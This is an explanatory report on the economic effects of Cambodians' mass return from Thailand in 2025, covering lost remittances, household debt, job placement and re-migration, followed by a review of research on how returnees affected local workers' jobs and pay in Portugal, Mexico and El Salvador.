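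CDRI counted around 910,000 returnees by August 11. The World Bank's *Cambodia Economic Update* (2025) gives 940,000 for June to early October, and the 2026 edition gives 958,000 from Thailand for the whole year. Since the World Bank's count starts in June, some of the 910,000 had probably come home before the fighting began on July 24. The return was therefore very fast, but took somewhat longer than the 18 days to August 11. CENTRAL's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a study by a Cambodian labor rights group, also dates the peak to July and August. During COVID-19, about 260,000 migrants came back, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Other Cost of Cambodia's Border War*.

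About 1.3 million Cambodians were working in Thailand in 2024, nearly half of them unregistered, and 345,000 were still there at the end of 2025. Official figures reproduced by the World Bank imply that 79% of the women and 70% of the men came home. Most returnees were from a few provinces next to Thailand. CDRI estimated that 339,000 were from Banteay Meanchey, more than a third of the province's projected population, and 224,000 were from Battambang, a fifth of its projected population. Relative to population, the shock in these provinces was several times the national average.

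Around 250,000 young people join Cambodia's workforce each year, so the returnees amounted to nearly four years' worth of new workers. Many had worked in construction in Thailand, but that industry was in a slump in Cambodia. The World Bank reports that the value of approved investment projects in construction and real estate fell from $6.4 billion in 2019 to $660 million in 2024. In August 2025, the United States also began charging a 19% tariff on Cambodian goods.

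The journey home used up savings. CENTRAL's respondents spent an average of about $300 on transport, food, brokers and unofficial fees at the border, three-quarters of a month's average pay in Thailand. A few extreme cases raise that average. One person reported paying 310,000 baht (about $8,900) in unofficial fees, about 30% of all such fees paid by the 527 respondents. Still, 8% of respondents had to borrow to get home, about $405 each.

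### What the lost remittances cost

Remittances were worth $2.6 billion in 2024, or 5.5% of GDP, and nearly 80% came from Thailand. The World Bank estimated the loss in three steps:

- 940,000 workers who each sent home $150 a month would have sent about $1.7 billion a year.
- Families do not cut their spending by the full amount of income they lose. The share they do cut is called the marginal propensity to consume, and the World Bank set it at 0.5. Half of $1.7 billion is $850 million a year.
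- Cambodia's GDP was about $47 billion, so the drop in spending equals 1.8% of GDP.

The first step probably counts too many workers. AKP's *Cambodia Secures Jobs for Over 650,000 Migrant Workers After Mass Return* (2026), from the state news agency, quotes a labor ministry spokesperson who said that just over 800,000 of the 950,000 returnees had been workers. With 800,000, the loss is $1.44 billion. Taking 70% of the remittances from Thailand gives a similar figure, about $1.5 billion. The second step probably understates the drop in spending, and the World Bank itself calls 0.5 conservative. Poor families in debt have little choice but to cut back when the money stops. If they cut spending by 80 cents for each dollar lost, a loss of $1.45 billion lowers spending by about 2.5% of GDP.

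Later data support the World Bank's figure for lost remittances. A loss of $1.7 billion, or 3.6% of GDP, would leave remittances at 1.9% of GDP a year. In the last quarter of 2025 they came to 0.5% of annual GDP, a rate of 2% a year. The overcount of workers may have made up for a loss that the estimate left out, such as smaller payments from the people still in Thailand.

The calculation leaves out anything returnees earn at home, but they also have to live on those earnings. Migrants in Thailand earned an average of $400 a month, kept about $250 and sent the rest to their families. The average wage in Cambodia was $248 a month. A returnee who earned that much and gave the family the same $150 would have $98 left to live on.

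Most of this did not show up in national output. The World Bank estimated growth of 4.8% for 2025, up from its earlier forecast, because exporters rushed goods to the United States before the tariff took effect. Poverty estimates better reflect the effect on families. CDRI found that about 30% of migrant households were already poor, compared with 19% of the whole population, and that poverty among migrant households could reach about 50% if returnees earned nothing. The World Bank simulated a milder case, in which 40% of returnees found work that maintained their families' living standards. In that simulation, poverty still rose by 20 percentage points among households with migrants in Thailand and by one point nationally.

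The national figure looks too low. A 20-point rise in one group adds one point to the national rate only if that group is about 5% of the population, and the returnees alone were more than 5%, not counting the relatives who lived on their wages. The simulation uses the same 2023 household survey as CDRI, and that survey undercounts migrants.

### Loans that families still had to repay

The World Bank puts returnees' average debt at $7,200. The same passage gives averages of $7,800 for formal loans and $2,400 for informal loans, which would total $10,200 if both covered all returnees. Each of those two averages probably covers only people who had that kind of loan. The average monthly repayments, $194 on formal loans and $106 on informal ones, therefore add up to $300 only for someone who had both.

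Other surveys give different figures for debt. In 2023 data, CDRI found that 31% of households with migrants held loans, averaging $5,000. In CENTRAL's October 2025 survey, 71% of returnees were in debt, owing an average of $5,500, including money borrowed from relatives.

Returnees had lost the wages that covered their repayments. The World Bank reports that 85% of the returnees in an August 2025 National Bank of Cambodia survey said their income had fallen to zero. Kyoto Review's *Mass Remigration as a Non-Traditional Threat in Cambodia* cites a survey of Cambodians who returned from Thailand in 2020, in which nearly a third had lost at least 40% of their income.

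| Monthly amount | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Average remittance from a worker in Thailand, before the return | 150 |
| Minimum pay with benefits in a Cambodian garment factory | 250 |
| Average wage in Cambodia (World Bank) | 248 |
| Average household income in CENTRAL's survey, October 2025 | 64 |
| Average household expenses in the same survey | 173 |
| Average repayment on a formal loan (World Bank) | 194 |
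| Average repayment on an informal loan (World Bank) | 106 |
| Average repayment in CENTRAL's survey | 220 |

A returnee who earned the average Cambodian wage and owed the average formal repayment had $54 a month left after paying it. Even before the return, one worker's remittance did not cover that repayment, so families had managed by sending several people. This protects a family if one migrant loses a job, but not if all of them have to return at once. Human Rights Watch interviewed a construction worker whose household had three people working in Thailand, all of whom came home. The family had gone down to two meals a day and stood to lose its land if it missed a monthly payment of more than $100. In CENTRAL's survey, 76% of respondents had returned with relatives.

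In that survey, 85% of indebted households could not keep up with their payments. Many loans came from microfinance institutions (MFIs), which lend small sums and often take land as security. Human Rights Watch found that credit officers commonly press borrowers to sell the land privately, without legal foreclosure. "We are afraid of the MFIs more than we are of the police," a 35-year-old farmworker told its researchers. To avoid a sale, people borrowed from neighbors and moneylenders. In one case that CENTRAL recorded in December 2025, a credit officer refused to leave a borrower's home until the family paid the bank with money from a private loan, so a repayment record would show the bank loan as up to date.

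Focus group participants in four provinces also said children were leaving school because their parents could no longer afford it. This is closer to what happened in Filipino families after 2005 than in Indonesian families, whose children stayed in school longer.

On July 30 the National Bank of Cambodia issued guidelines that "encouraged" lenders to offer returnees relief but did not specify what kind. None of the 56 people Human Rights Watch interviewed had received any meaningful relief. The nine people CENTRAL interviewed again in December said banks had turned down requests to suspend payments.

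### How many found work, and when

Kyoto Review reports that on September 10 the labor ministry counted about 220,000 returnees in formal jobs and tens of thousands more in informal work. By early October the authorities had helped about 300,000 into work, roughly a third of all returnees. The World Bank puts the number in work at 620,000 by early 2026, with about 230,000 still unemployed. AKP's *Progress Report* (2026) gives figures up to April 10 that a cabinet meeting had adopted.

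| Date | Returnees in work | Formal jobs | Informal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2025 | No total | 220,000 | Tens of thousands |
| Early October 2025 | 300,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| Early 2026 | 620,000 | 310,000 | 310,000 |
| Late March 2026 | Over 650,000 | Over 330,000 | Over 320,000 |
| April 10, 2026 | About 650,000 | About 340,000 | About 310,000 |

Formal hiring came early and then slowed. Between October 2025 and early 2026, the number of returnees in formal jobs rose by 70,000, while the number in informal work rose by 250,000. Part of that increase may come from a change in whom officials counted, because the October figure covers people the authorities had "assisted" and the later figures seem to include people who found work on their own. The total number in work hardly changed after March.

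The 620,000 returnees who were working made up 64% of the 973,000 migrants who came home from all countries in 2025, or about 78% of the 800,000 whom the ministry considers former workers. The 230,000 unemployed were more than a quarter of those who were working or known to be unemployed.

The World Bank thought 240,000 formal placements in three months seemed high, and checked the number against the jobs that companies promised in newly approved investment projects. Outside the special economic zones, companies promised about 331,000 jobs in the first nine months of 2025, up from 182,000 in the same months of 2024. The Bank calculated this increase as 181,000, which came close to 240,000 when added to jobs inside the zones. But the increase is 149,000, which leaves the sum about 25,000 short of 240,000. The promised jobs are also only plans, some of which predate the workers' return.

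Better evidence came in 2026. Formal employment grew by 401,000 (22%) during 2025, to 2.2 million. Garment factories added 210,000 of those jobs, and makers of shoes, bags, tires and appliances were also hiring. If 310,000 returnees took formal jobs, they filled more than three-quarters of the increase, in a year when some 250,000 young people were also looking for work. That is possible, but returnees would have had to do much better than their experience suggests.

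The workers returned during an export boom that came partly from a rush to beat the American tariff. In the first quarter of 2026, garments, travel goods and footwear added 4 percentage points to export growth, down from 9.3 a year earlier. Jobs that factories created to fill early orders may not last.

The informal half of the total is much weaker evidence of absorption. The World Bank estimates that 41% of all informal workers in Cambodia earn $30 or less a month. The official total counts a returnee who earns that much selling vegetables the same as a garment worker who earns $250. It may also include unpaid work for relatives, which the World Bank found had spread quickly in Cambodia after the pandemic began. A household with a small plot can put three returned relatives to work on it without growing much more rice.

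*Economic Reintegration of Returnees and Border-Province Development Strategies in the Post-Conflict Period* (2026), a brief by CDRI and the Southeast and East Asian research body ERIA, concludes that job matching helped many returnees find work, but that their incomes fell and their skills still did not fit the jobs. It recommends that the government judge reintegration by income and productivity instead of the number of people in work.

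### Why the vacancies did not fit the workers

On August 10 the labor ministry reported about 190,000 vacancies. If each had gone to a returnee, about 720,000 returnees would still have had no job. The vacancies were also in the wrong places. CDRI found 80% of them in six provinces, including Phnom Penh, that already drew workers from the rest of the country, and few were near the Thai border.

This gap widened during the year. Phnom Penh accounted for nearly half of the growth in formal jobs in 2025, and Kampong Speu, the province to its west, for more than a fifth. Garment employment fell by 36% in the provinces outside the main industrial areas. A returnee from Banteay Meanchey who wanted a factory job had to pay for the bus, and for a room and food while searching. People told Human Rights Watch that this cost too much. A 28-year-old man said that factories hired through connections and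 that returnees had none.

More than 70% of the openings were in manufacturing, mostly garments, travel goods and footwear. Only 4 to 5% of returnees had relevant experience, according to the World Bank. One 32-year-old woman took a garment factory's three-day skills test and failed because she could not sew.

Surveys differ on what work the returnees had done in Thailand. The National Bank's August survey found that 43% had worked in manufacturing, 30% in construction and 18% in agriculture. CDRI's estimates, based on the 2023 household survey, were 42% in construction, 15% in agriculture and only 8% in manufacturing. The families that the household survey misses may have been more likely to work in factories. The mismatch holds with either set of figures, because Thai factory work does not necessarily involve sewing.

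Age and sex also mattered. Women hold about 73% of the formal jobs in garments, travel goods and footwear. The World Bank describes returnees as typically older, male and rural. But the previous edition of its report called most of them young, and CDRI put 96% of migrants between 18 and 40, so "older" makes sense only compared with the workers these factories prefer. Some returnees CENTRAL interviewed had run into age limits.

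Childcare probably kept some women from taking jobs that otherwise suited them. Women were 43% of the people who came home in 2025, and 80% of CENTRAL's respondents, men and women, had children. CENTRAL's interviewers visited villages in the daytime and met more women than men because some of the men were out doing informal work or looking for jobs elsewhere in Cambodia. A mother who takes a job near Phnom Penh has to bring her children with her or leave them with a relative. She faced the same choice in Thailand, but average pay there was about 60% higher.

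Farming was an option for a minority. CDRI estimated that 10 to 20% of migrant households in the main home provinces had one to two hectares or more, enough to grow vegetables or fruit for sale. It thought most of the others would need wage work. Rice prices also collapsed in 2025, so the crop most of them knew how to grow paid less.

### What the government did

From June 2025 officials at the border registered returnees, simplified their paperwork and handed out food. The labor ministry then set up a job-matching hotline, held job fairs around the country and referred returnees directly to factories and training colleges. It also introduced competency tests, which let returnees certify skills learned in Thailand without taking a full course. The government approved more investment projects and gave livelihood grants through its National Social Assistance Fund.

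These measures offered much less to people who could not move to a factory town and start work quickly. Cambodia has no unemployment benefit, and Human Rights Watch cites International Labour Organization data showing that no unemployed person there receives social security. In CENTRAL's survey, 30.5% of returnees had received help of any kind, mostly food or transport. Of the 527 returnees, 14 had received cash, one had received help finding a job and one had received vocational training. Only 11% had heard of the ministry's training programs, though 55% wanted training.

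The World Bank recommended cash transfers in both of its reports. In December 2025 it proposed emergency payments to vulnerable returnees, especially women over 40, combined with training and public works. In June 2026, after the war in the Gulf had pushed up fuel prices, the Bank proposed paying households about $45 a month for three to six months, through the national register of poor households and programs for returnees. This would cost about $30 million a month, which implies roughly 670,000 households, many of them without returnees. Cutting fuel taxes for everyone would cost about $50 million a month.

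Cambodia could afford the payments. Six months of them would cost about $180 million, or 0.4% of GDP, and the government ended 2025 with a surplus of 0.6%. But $45 is less than a quarter of the average monthly repayment on a formal loan. A family without debts could spend the money on food, but much of a heavily indebted family's payment would go to its lender. CENTRAL and Human Rights Watch also ask for relief on the loans, and CENTRAL wants help concentrated in the first 8 to 12 weeks after return, before families sell land or take children out of school.

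### Official figures and returnees' accounts

The labor ministry's count of 650,000 returnees in work and CENTRAL's survey appeared within weeks of each other in March 2026. AKP's *Cambodian Returnees Rebut NGO Claims of Job Scarcity, Citing Surging Domestic Employment* (2026) quotes factory workers in Kampong Speu who said there was plenty of work. Those workers already had jobs, so their accounts cannot show how many other returnees did not find work.

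CENTRAL's survey leans the other way. Its interviewers chose villages where they knew returnees were living and talked to the people they found there, so they would have missed anyone who had moved to a factory near Phnom Penh. The survey also took place in October, when the government said that only about a third of returnees had been placed. The $64 average household income probably describes people who were still in the villages three months after the return, and it is too low for returnees as a whole by 2026.

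Even so, the two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the authorities had helped a third of returnees into work by October, a random sample of 527 would have included about 175 of them. CENTRAL found only one person who reported help with a job. Absence from the villages explains some of the difference, but it would have to explain nearly all of it for both accounts to be right. More likely, the official total also counts many people who would say they found the work themselves.

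Thang reports in *Returning migrant workers battle debt and limited opportunities* that factories had hired only about 7,000 returnees. The ministry's figure for returnees in formal jobs is 330,000, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things. Total formal employment rose by 401,000, which suggests that employers did hire many people, but it does not show how many of them had returned from Thailand. Officials have not published data that would let others check.

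Human Rights Watch's evidence comes from a narrower group, 56 people interviewed in the province with the most returnees and few of the vacancies. The interviews are good evidence on how lenders behave and why people could not take the jobs on offer, but they cannot establish how common unemployment was.

### Plans to leave again

In August 2025, CENTRAL interviewed 803 returnees, of whom 57% planned to stay in Cambodia, 30% were undecided and 13% planned to go back to Thailand. In October, 53% of a new sample planned to migrate again. The surveys covered different people in different provinces, so they do not measure whether individuals changed their minds. But even if everyone undecided in August had chosen to migrate, the share would have risen only to 43%. Either some people who had meant to stay had given up on finding work, or the October sample included more people who had given up.

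Of those who planned to leave, 78% wanted to return to Thailand, 13% wanted to go to South Korea and 5% to Japan. CDRI found from the 2023 survey that families with a migrant in Korea received about $3,000 a year per household member, compared with $650 for families with a migrant in Thailand. But few Cambodians get to Korea, and nearly 70% of CENTRAL's respondents had no more than a primary education.

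Returning to Thailand was difficult. Thai police arrested about 300 Cambodians who tried to cross without permission between mid-June and September 2025. On November 10, after tensions rose again, Thailand's prime minister suspended a policy that let about 100,000 Cambodian workers stay for another year after their permits expired. Fighting resumed in December. That month, some workers were flying back to their old construction jobs through agencies at high cost, while others were preparing to go to Malaysia to earn money to repay their debts.

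A returnee from Banteay Meanchey told CENTRAL that workers from Myanmar and Laos had taken over many Cambodians' jobs in Thailand. CDRI's *Navigating the Economic Transition of Cambodia's Returning Workforce* (2025) had already raised the possibility that Thailand would hire from more countries, leaving little room for Cambodians to return in large numbers even after the border reopened.

Official figures suggest that some returnees had left again by spring 2026. AKP reports that about 770,000 were still "living and working" in Cambodia on April 10. If that number covers everyone who came home, about 180,000 people had left again or dropped out of the count. If it covers only former workers, at least 30,000 had. The 770,000 must include about 120,000 people without jobs, since only 650,000 were employed. A few months earlier, 230,000 returnees were unemployed, so that group shrank by about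 110,000 while only 30,000 found work. Many of the others may have stopped looking for work or gone abroad.

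## What happened to the jobs and pay of people who had never left?

Cambodia's official counts cover only returnees, not their neighbors who never went to Thailand. Those neighbors suddenly had more competitors for the same work and customers with less money to spend. Economists have estimated how returning migrants affected such people in Portugal, Mexico and El Salvador. Most found that their pay fell or that fewer of them had jobs with an employer, but estimated pay losses range from about 2% to more than half.

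### Three forces and a formula

Returnees compete with people who do the same work. When bricklayers come home from abroad, for example, employers can fill bricklaying jobs at lower pay. Returnees can also raise demand for other kinds of worker. A builder who can hire bricklayers for less takes on more projects and needs more electricians and bookkeepers. A returnee who learned better methods abroad may make coworkers more productive. Lost remittances reduce demand for almost everyone's work, because families who lived on money from abroad buy less and stop building.

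A standard formula from labor economics combines these forces:

log wage change = (demand shift − supply shift) ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

For small changes, a log change is nearly the same as a percentage change. The four terms are:

- The supply shift is the percentage change in the number of people who want to work at the old wage. Returnees raise it.
- The demand shift is the percentage change in the number of workers employers want at the old wage. Lost remittances lower it, and new projects raise it.
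- The demand elasticity is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1%.
- The supply elasticity is the percentage by which people cut back their work when pay falls by 1%.

The formula follows from the assumption that pay moves until employers want as many workers as there are people willing to work. Suppose returnees increase the supply of workers by 10%, lost remittances reduce demand for workers by 2%, the demand elasticity is 1 and the supply elasticity is 0.5. Pay then changes by (−2 − 10) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = −8%. Employment rises by 6%, the 10% increase in supply minus the 4% (0.5 × 8) who stop working because pay is lower.

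In a town that had 100 workers, 110 people now want work at the old wage, but employers want to hire only 98. After the wage falls 8%, 106 people have jobs. A labor survey would show employment growing, even though everyone who had a job before the returnees came earns less.

If a minimum wage or a union contract keeps pay from falling, the number of jobs stays at 98 and 12 people go without work. The same shock can therefore reduce pay in one country and jobs in another. Electricians in the same town might do better. If none come home and cheaper bricklaying raises demand for electricians by 3%, their pay rises by 2% (3 ÷ 1.5).

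The elasticities also change over time. Employers who can build workshops and buy machines will eventually take on more workers for a given fall in pay. With a demand elasticity of 3, pay in the example falls by 3.4% (12 ÷ 3.5).

### Portugal after 1975

In April 1974 a military coup ended Portugal's dictatorship, and the new rulers soon gave up the country's African colonies. As civil war approached in Angola and Mozambique, the Portuguese settlers there fled. Close to half a million people, known as *retornados*, arrived in Portugal between 1974 and 1976, when the country had a population of nine million.

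The returnees to Portugal competed unusually directly with the people already there. About 78% had been born in Portugal, nearly all were ethnic Portuguese, and 29% of those of working age had secondary or higher education, compared with 13% of natives. *Der Spiegel* reported in 1978 that employers preferred them because they were less likely to join a union.

In *Cousins from overseas*, Bohnet, Peralta and Pereira dos Santos (2025) compared 303 municipalities using the 1960 and 1981 censuses to see whether natives' work changed differently where there were more returnees. In 1981, working-age returnees equaled 3.6% of working-age natives on average, and more than 15% in some municipalities. The census files identified returnees individually but not natives, so the economists calculated figures for natives by subtracting returnees from each municipality's total.

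Simply comparing places that received many returnees with places that received few would be misleading, because returnees could choose where to live. If they settled where jobs were plentiful, those places would look healthy despite the extra competition. The economists therefore used returnees' birthplaces as an instrument, a variable that influences where returnees went but should have no other connection with local job trends. About 40% of the returnees born in Portugal were living in their home municipality in 1981.

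The instrument works in three steps:

1. The economists divided returnees by where they had lived in 1973: Angola, Mozambique or another colony.
2. They assigned each group to municipalities in proportion to where its Portuguese-born members had been born. If 1% of the Portuguese-born returnees from Angola came from one town, the prediction gives it 1% of all 189,000 returnees from Angola in the sample, or about 1,900 people.
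3. They divided the predicted number of returnees by a predicted number of natives, based on where people with each level of education had lived in 1960. This avoids errors caused by natives who moved away from the returnees.

The estimates then use only the part of each municipality's returnee share that this prediction explains. With this instrument, each extra percentage point of returnees was associated with a fall of 1.9 points in the share of native men who worked for an employer, compared with 1.0 point without it. The difference suggests that returnees had settled in places with better prospects.

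| Share of working-age natives | Men: change per extra point of returnees | Men: change at the average inflow | Women: change per extra point | Women: change at the average inflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working or looking for work | −0.5 | −1.9 | −1.7 | −5.9 |
| Working | −0.6 | −2.1 | −1.6 | −5.8 |
| Working for an employer | −1.9 | −6.9 | −1.6 | −5.6 |
| Self-employed without staff | +0.7 | +2.6 | No clear change | No clear change |

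Men who lost or never got wage jobs seem to have partly made up for it by working for themselves. Women mostly ended up outside the labor force, though some may have done unpaid work in family businesses, which the census could easily miss.

The best-known figures from this research come from *Cousins from Overseas*, a 2022 working paper by Bohnet, Peralta and Pereira dos Santos. It reported that the returnees reduced dependent employment, meaning work for an employer, by 15% among native men and 62% among native women. The published version drops both percentages, and its estimates are about a third smaller. The main change in method was to control for how much manufacturing and internal migration each municipality had in 1960. Dividing the new estimates by the 1960 levels, as the working paper did, gives falls of about 10% for men and 44% for women.

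Even the 44% figure overstates the loss for women. The share of native women working for an employer rose from 12.7% in 1960 to 20.4% in 1981, but the estimates imply that it would have reached about 26% without the returnees. Measured against that level, the loss is 22%. The same calculation for men gives 11%, so the proportional loss was about twice as large for women as for men, not four times as large.

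### What a 21-year gap can hide

The last usable census before the returnees came was in 1960, because the government replaced the 1970 census with a survey of a non-random 20% of the population that collected little information about work. The comparison therefore covers 21 years, and the returnees were present for only the last five to seven.

Portugal changed in many other ways during that time. More than a million Portuguese emigrated during the 1960s and early 1970s, many of them to France. The colonial war took young men out of the labor market. After the coup, new governments introduced a minimum wage, nationalized industries and broke up estates in the south, and in 1978 the International Monetary Fund intervened. If the towns that had sent people to Africa had also been changing for other reasons since 1960, the estimates would wrongly attribute some of that change to the returnees.

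Bohnet and colleagues tested for this in several ways. Between 1950 and 1960, employment changed no differently in places that later took in more returnees. This is reassuring, but it does not cover 1960 to 1974, when most of the emigration took place. They also left out the regions with the worst political conflict and land seizures, and added controls for emigration, population growth and access to markets. The fall in jobs with an employer remained in every test, at 1.4 to 1.9 points per extra point of returnees for men and 1.3 to 1.6 for women.

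The men's move into self-employment mostly disappeared when the economists controlled for emigration between 1955 and 1974. The gain fell from 0.7 points to 0.1, which could easily be chance, so in the published version they call the evidence on self-employment only "suggestive". With the same control, the fall in men's labor force participation nearly doubled, to 1.0 point. Men without jobs may have left the labor force in larger numbers than the main estimates imply.

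The gap also makes the timing unclear. The effect in 1981 could be what remained of a much bigger loss in 1976, or it could still have been growing. The natives of 1981 were not all the same people as those of 1960. Someone aged 50 in 1960 had retired by 1981, and someone aged 25 in 1981 had been a small child in 1960. The estimates show fewer women in the labor force, which probably reflects many young women who never found a first job as well as some who lost one.

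### Pay in Portugal, and earlier estimates

Portugal has no wage figures by municipality for these years, so the economists compared 21 industries within each district. Returnees had gone into industries that paid better in 1973, and pay then rose more slowly up to 1980 in the industries with more returnees. This comparison does not use the birthplace instrument, so part of the pattern may come from problems in those industries unrelated to returnees.

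Bohnet and colleagues use pay to explain why women lost so much. Women's pay rose from 64% of men's in 1974 to 75% in 1978. If working returnees, most of whom were men, held down men's pay, employers had less reason to hire women as cheaper substitutes. That is plausible, but the minimum wage introduced in 1974 would also have narrowed the gap by raising the pay of the lowest earners, many of whom were women.

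Bohnet and colleagues summarize earlier research, which reached mixed conclusions. In 1996 William Carrington and Pedro de Lima compared Portugal with Spain and France and found that the returnees had very modest effects. Within Portugal, they found that wages had grown more slowly in districts where more returnees settled. Comparing countries cannot separate the effects of the returnees from those of the revolution, and comparing districts misses any harm the returnees did nationwide. They also had wage data only for farming and construction, whereas most returnees went into better-paid work.

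In 2017 Erik Mäkelä compared Portugal with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the shock. Portuguese wages were about 8% lower than the comparison group's in 1977 and 55% lower in 1985. The gap kept growing for a decade after people stopped arriving, so it probably has more to do with Portugal's economic crises than with the returnees.

The newer study also separated returnees born in Portugal from those born in the colonies, which required a second instrument. The government had rented hotels, campsites and holiday homes for returnees with nowhere to go, who more often lacked relatives in Portugal. The economists used each municipality's lodging capacity in 1973, which ranged from zero to 15,034 places, to predict where the colony-born settled.

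The losses came from the Portuguese-born returnees. Each extra point of them reduced the share of natives working for an employer by 2.4 points among men and 2.0 among women. Most estimates for the colony-born, who were younger and even better educated, are indistinguishable from zero, though the margins of error are very wide. In one estimate, each extra point of colony-born returnees raised native women's employment by 6 points, which is hard to believe. Towns with many hotels in 1973 probably gained tourism jobs between 1960 and 1981 whether or not returnees came, and many of those jobs would have gone to women.

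### Mexico under US enforcement

In 2008 the United States began Secure Communities, a program that gave immigration officials the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested, so that they could quickly find and deport those without papers. The program reached counties at different times over the next few years, and migrants from different Mexican towns tend to live in different parts of the United States. Two similar Mexican towns could therefore have very different numbers of people sent home.

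Pearson (2026), in *Immigration Enforcement and Origin Country Labor Markets*, used these differences to estimate how the deportations affected pay in Mexico. Monthly earnings fell, most of all for workers who resembled the returnees. Pearson's earlier summary, *Sent back home*, gives the size of the effects found in a draft of the study. In that draft, Pearson predicted the number of deportees for 2,300 municipalities by multiplying deportations from each US state by the share of that state's undocumented Mexicans who came from the municipality. In the average municipality, deportations reduced 2015 earnings by 5.5% for men without a high school education, the group that included most returnees, and by 2.1% for women without one.

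Lost remittances cannot explain this fall, because in the affected municipalities more households received money from abroad and the total amount rose, possibly because returnees began receiving money from relatives who stayed in the United States. Earnings also fell among workers whose households received no remittances, so the fall did not happen simply because the extra money let people work less. Competition from returnees is the most likely cause.

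In the draft, earnings fell less in places with a bank branch or a dense road network. Banks let people borrow and work less while pay was low, which raises the elasticity of labor supply. Roads made it easier for firms to expand, which raises the elasticity of labor demand. In the formula, raising either elasticity makes the fall in wages smaller. Many deportees went home to places with few banks or roads.

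Deportations also led to more emigration. For every two additional predicted deportees, about one more person left for the United States without papers. These emigrants may have been returnees trying again or neighbors whose pay had fallen, but either way fewer people stayed to compete for local jobs.

*The Impact of Return Migration on Employment and Wages in Mexican Cities* (Diodato, Hausmann and Neffke, 2023) uses involuntary returns to isolate the effect of return migration. Pay fell for workers in the returnees' own occupations and rose for workers in other occupations. If a returned machine operator joins a furniture factory, for example, other machine operators earn less, but the factory's supervisors and drivers may earn more. Both effects were temporary and limited to workers in the same city and industry as the returnees. But the industries that hired returnees kept higher employment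 in the long run, so the returns changed what the cities produced.

The Upjohn Institute's *How changes in migration to the U.S. affect Mexico’s labor market* summarizes a study by Gonzalo Ares de Parga-Regalado and Marta Prato of people who had never left. When the emigration rate from a local labor market fell by 1 percentage point, the share of workers in formal jobs rose by 1.45 points, and pay in formal private jobs fell by 10 pesos a day, or 3.8%. Overall employment hardly changed.

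In Indonesia, by contrast, the ban on domestic work in Saudi Arabia pushed people into informal work. The Mexicans who would have emigrated seem to have had the schooling for formal jobs, which many of the Indonesian women lacked. They were not necessarily better off at home, since the formal jobs they took paid far less than work in the United States. The Mexican result also means that some of the harm fell on people who already had good jobs and had never planned to leave.

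### El Salvador

About a quarter of people born in El Salvador live abroad, most of them in the United States, and remittances equal about 25% of GDP. Between 2000 and 2020 the country received 315,000 deportees, nearly 5% of its population. In *Beyond the Border*, Ambrosius, Quigua and Velásquez (2025) measured each Salvadoran municipality's exposure to Secure Communities using 569,000 passport applications that migrants filed at consulates before 2008. If a third of a municipality's migrants lived in counties that had joined the program, its exposure was 0.33. They compared exposure with survey data on 209,644 households from 2009 to 2019.

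Average exposure over the period was 0.51. Compared with having no exposure, this level had the following effects:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of average exposure |
|---|---|
| Households with a member abroad | 5.6 percentage points fewer |
| Households receiving remittances | 20% less likely |
| Hourly pay, all wage workers | −33% |
| Hourly pay, male wage workers | −54% |
| Hourly income, self-employed men | −21% |
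| Household income, total spending and food spending per person | Lower, but too uncertain to tell from no change |

The losses were largest for men with little education, farm workers, and people without a contract or social insurance. People were also less likely to have a job in the year after exposure rose. That effect soon disappeared, but the fall in pay grew in the second and third years. College graduates earned more, perhaps because cheaper labor allowed their employers to expand, but the survey included few of them. Employers as a group saw no clear change in income.

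Average pay may have fallen partly because returnees took poorly paid jobs, which would lower the average even if nobody else's pay changed. Ambrosius and colleagues calculated that this effect could lower average pay by at most 22%, well short of the 33% fall, even if returnees made up 10% of the workforce and earned the lowest wages possible. They conclude that people already there lost pay too. They think the supply of workers rose by more than the number of deportees, because others gave up on emigrating and families who had lost remittances had to accept jobs they would once have turned down.

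The direction of these results is believable, but the size probably isn't. With the elasticities in the earlier example, pay would fall by a third only if labor supply outgrew demand by roughly half the workforce. Deportations over two decades added far fewer workers than that, even with a generous allowance for people who stayed home. Salvadoran wages may respond more sharply than in the example, since small farms without irrigation have little use for extra workers. But if men's hourly pay had fallen by half, household income should have dropped clearly, and it did not.

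The method also has weaknesses. Exposure differed between municipalities only from 2009 to 2013, and the survey data begin in 2009, so the economists could not check whether pay in those municipalities had followed similar trends before then. They instead compared value-added tax receipts from 2000 to 2007 and found no differences in trend, but tax receipts are a poor measure of informal farm work.

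Pay fell more in municipalities with high youth unemployment, gangs and many murders, where new businesses were unlikely to open. It also fell more in municipalities that had started out less poor and less dependent on farming. The economists argue that remittances had lifted families there out of badly paid farm work, and that losing that money pushed them back into it.

### Why the results differ

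Some of the disagreement comes from what the economists could measure. The Portuguese study has detailed figures on jobs but only rough ones on pay, so it mostly finds lost jobs, while the studies of Mexico and El Salvador have good figures on pay. The labor markets also worked differently. Many Portuguese workers had a minimum wage or a union that kept pay from falling far, so employers hired fewer natives instead. Informal farm laborers in El Salvador have neither, so their pay can fall until everyone who needs work has some.

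The effects also depended on who could afford to stop working. Many Portuguese women in the 1970s were second earners whose families could get by without their pay. Salvadoran families who lost remittances needed more earners, and Mexican employment stayed high whatever happened to pay. Economists would say the Portuguese women's labor supply was more elastic. In the formula, more elastic supply means that wages fall less but more people are out of work.

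| Study | Extra workers | Who lost | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal (Bohnet and colleagues) | Well-educated settlers, mostly born in Portugal | Natives working for an employer, especially women | Nobody clearly |
| Mexico (Pearson) | Deportees, mostly men without a high school education | Workers like them | Not reported |
| Mexico (Diodato and colleagues) | Returnees, identified through involuntary returns | Workers in the same occupations, for a time | Other workers in the same city and industry, for a time |
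| Mexico (Ares de Parga-Regalado and Prato) | People who no longer emigrated | Formal private-sector workers | Those who got formal jobs at home, compared with informal work |
| El Salvador (Ambrosius and colleagues) | Deportees and people who no longer emigrated | Low-educated men, especially in farming | Perhaps college graduates |

The extra workers also differed in the skills and money they brought. Many Mexican returnees had worked in American industries long enough to learn skills useful to the Mexican firms that hired them. In El Salvador, more than 80% of deportees had been in the United States for less than a year, so they brought back few skills, little money and often a debt for the journey. The Portuguese settlers had skills, but mostly for jobs that natives wanted.

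Remittances fell in El Salvador but rose in the Mexican municipalities Pearson studied. Ambrosius and colleagues cite other research that found a fall in Mexico too, so the disagreement is partly about methods. Losing remittances mattered more in El Salvador, where they were such a large share of national income that shopkeepers and farmers would have lost customers just as more people came looking for work. Renewed emigration also seems to have relieved the pressure more in Mexico, where about one new emigrant left for every two deportees, than in El Salvador, where fewer households had anyone abroad.

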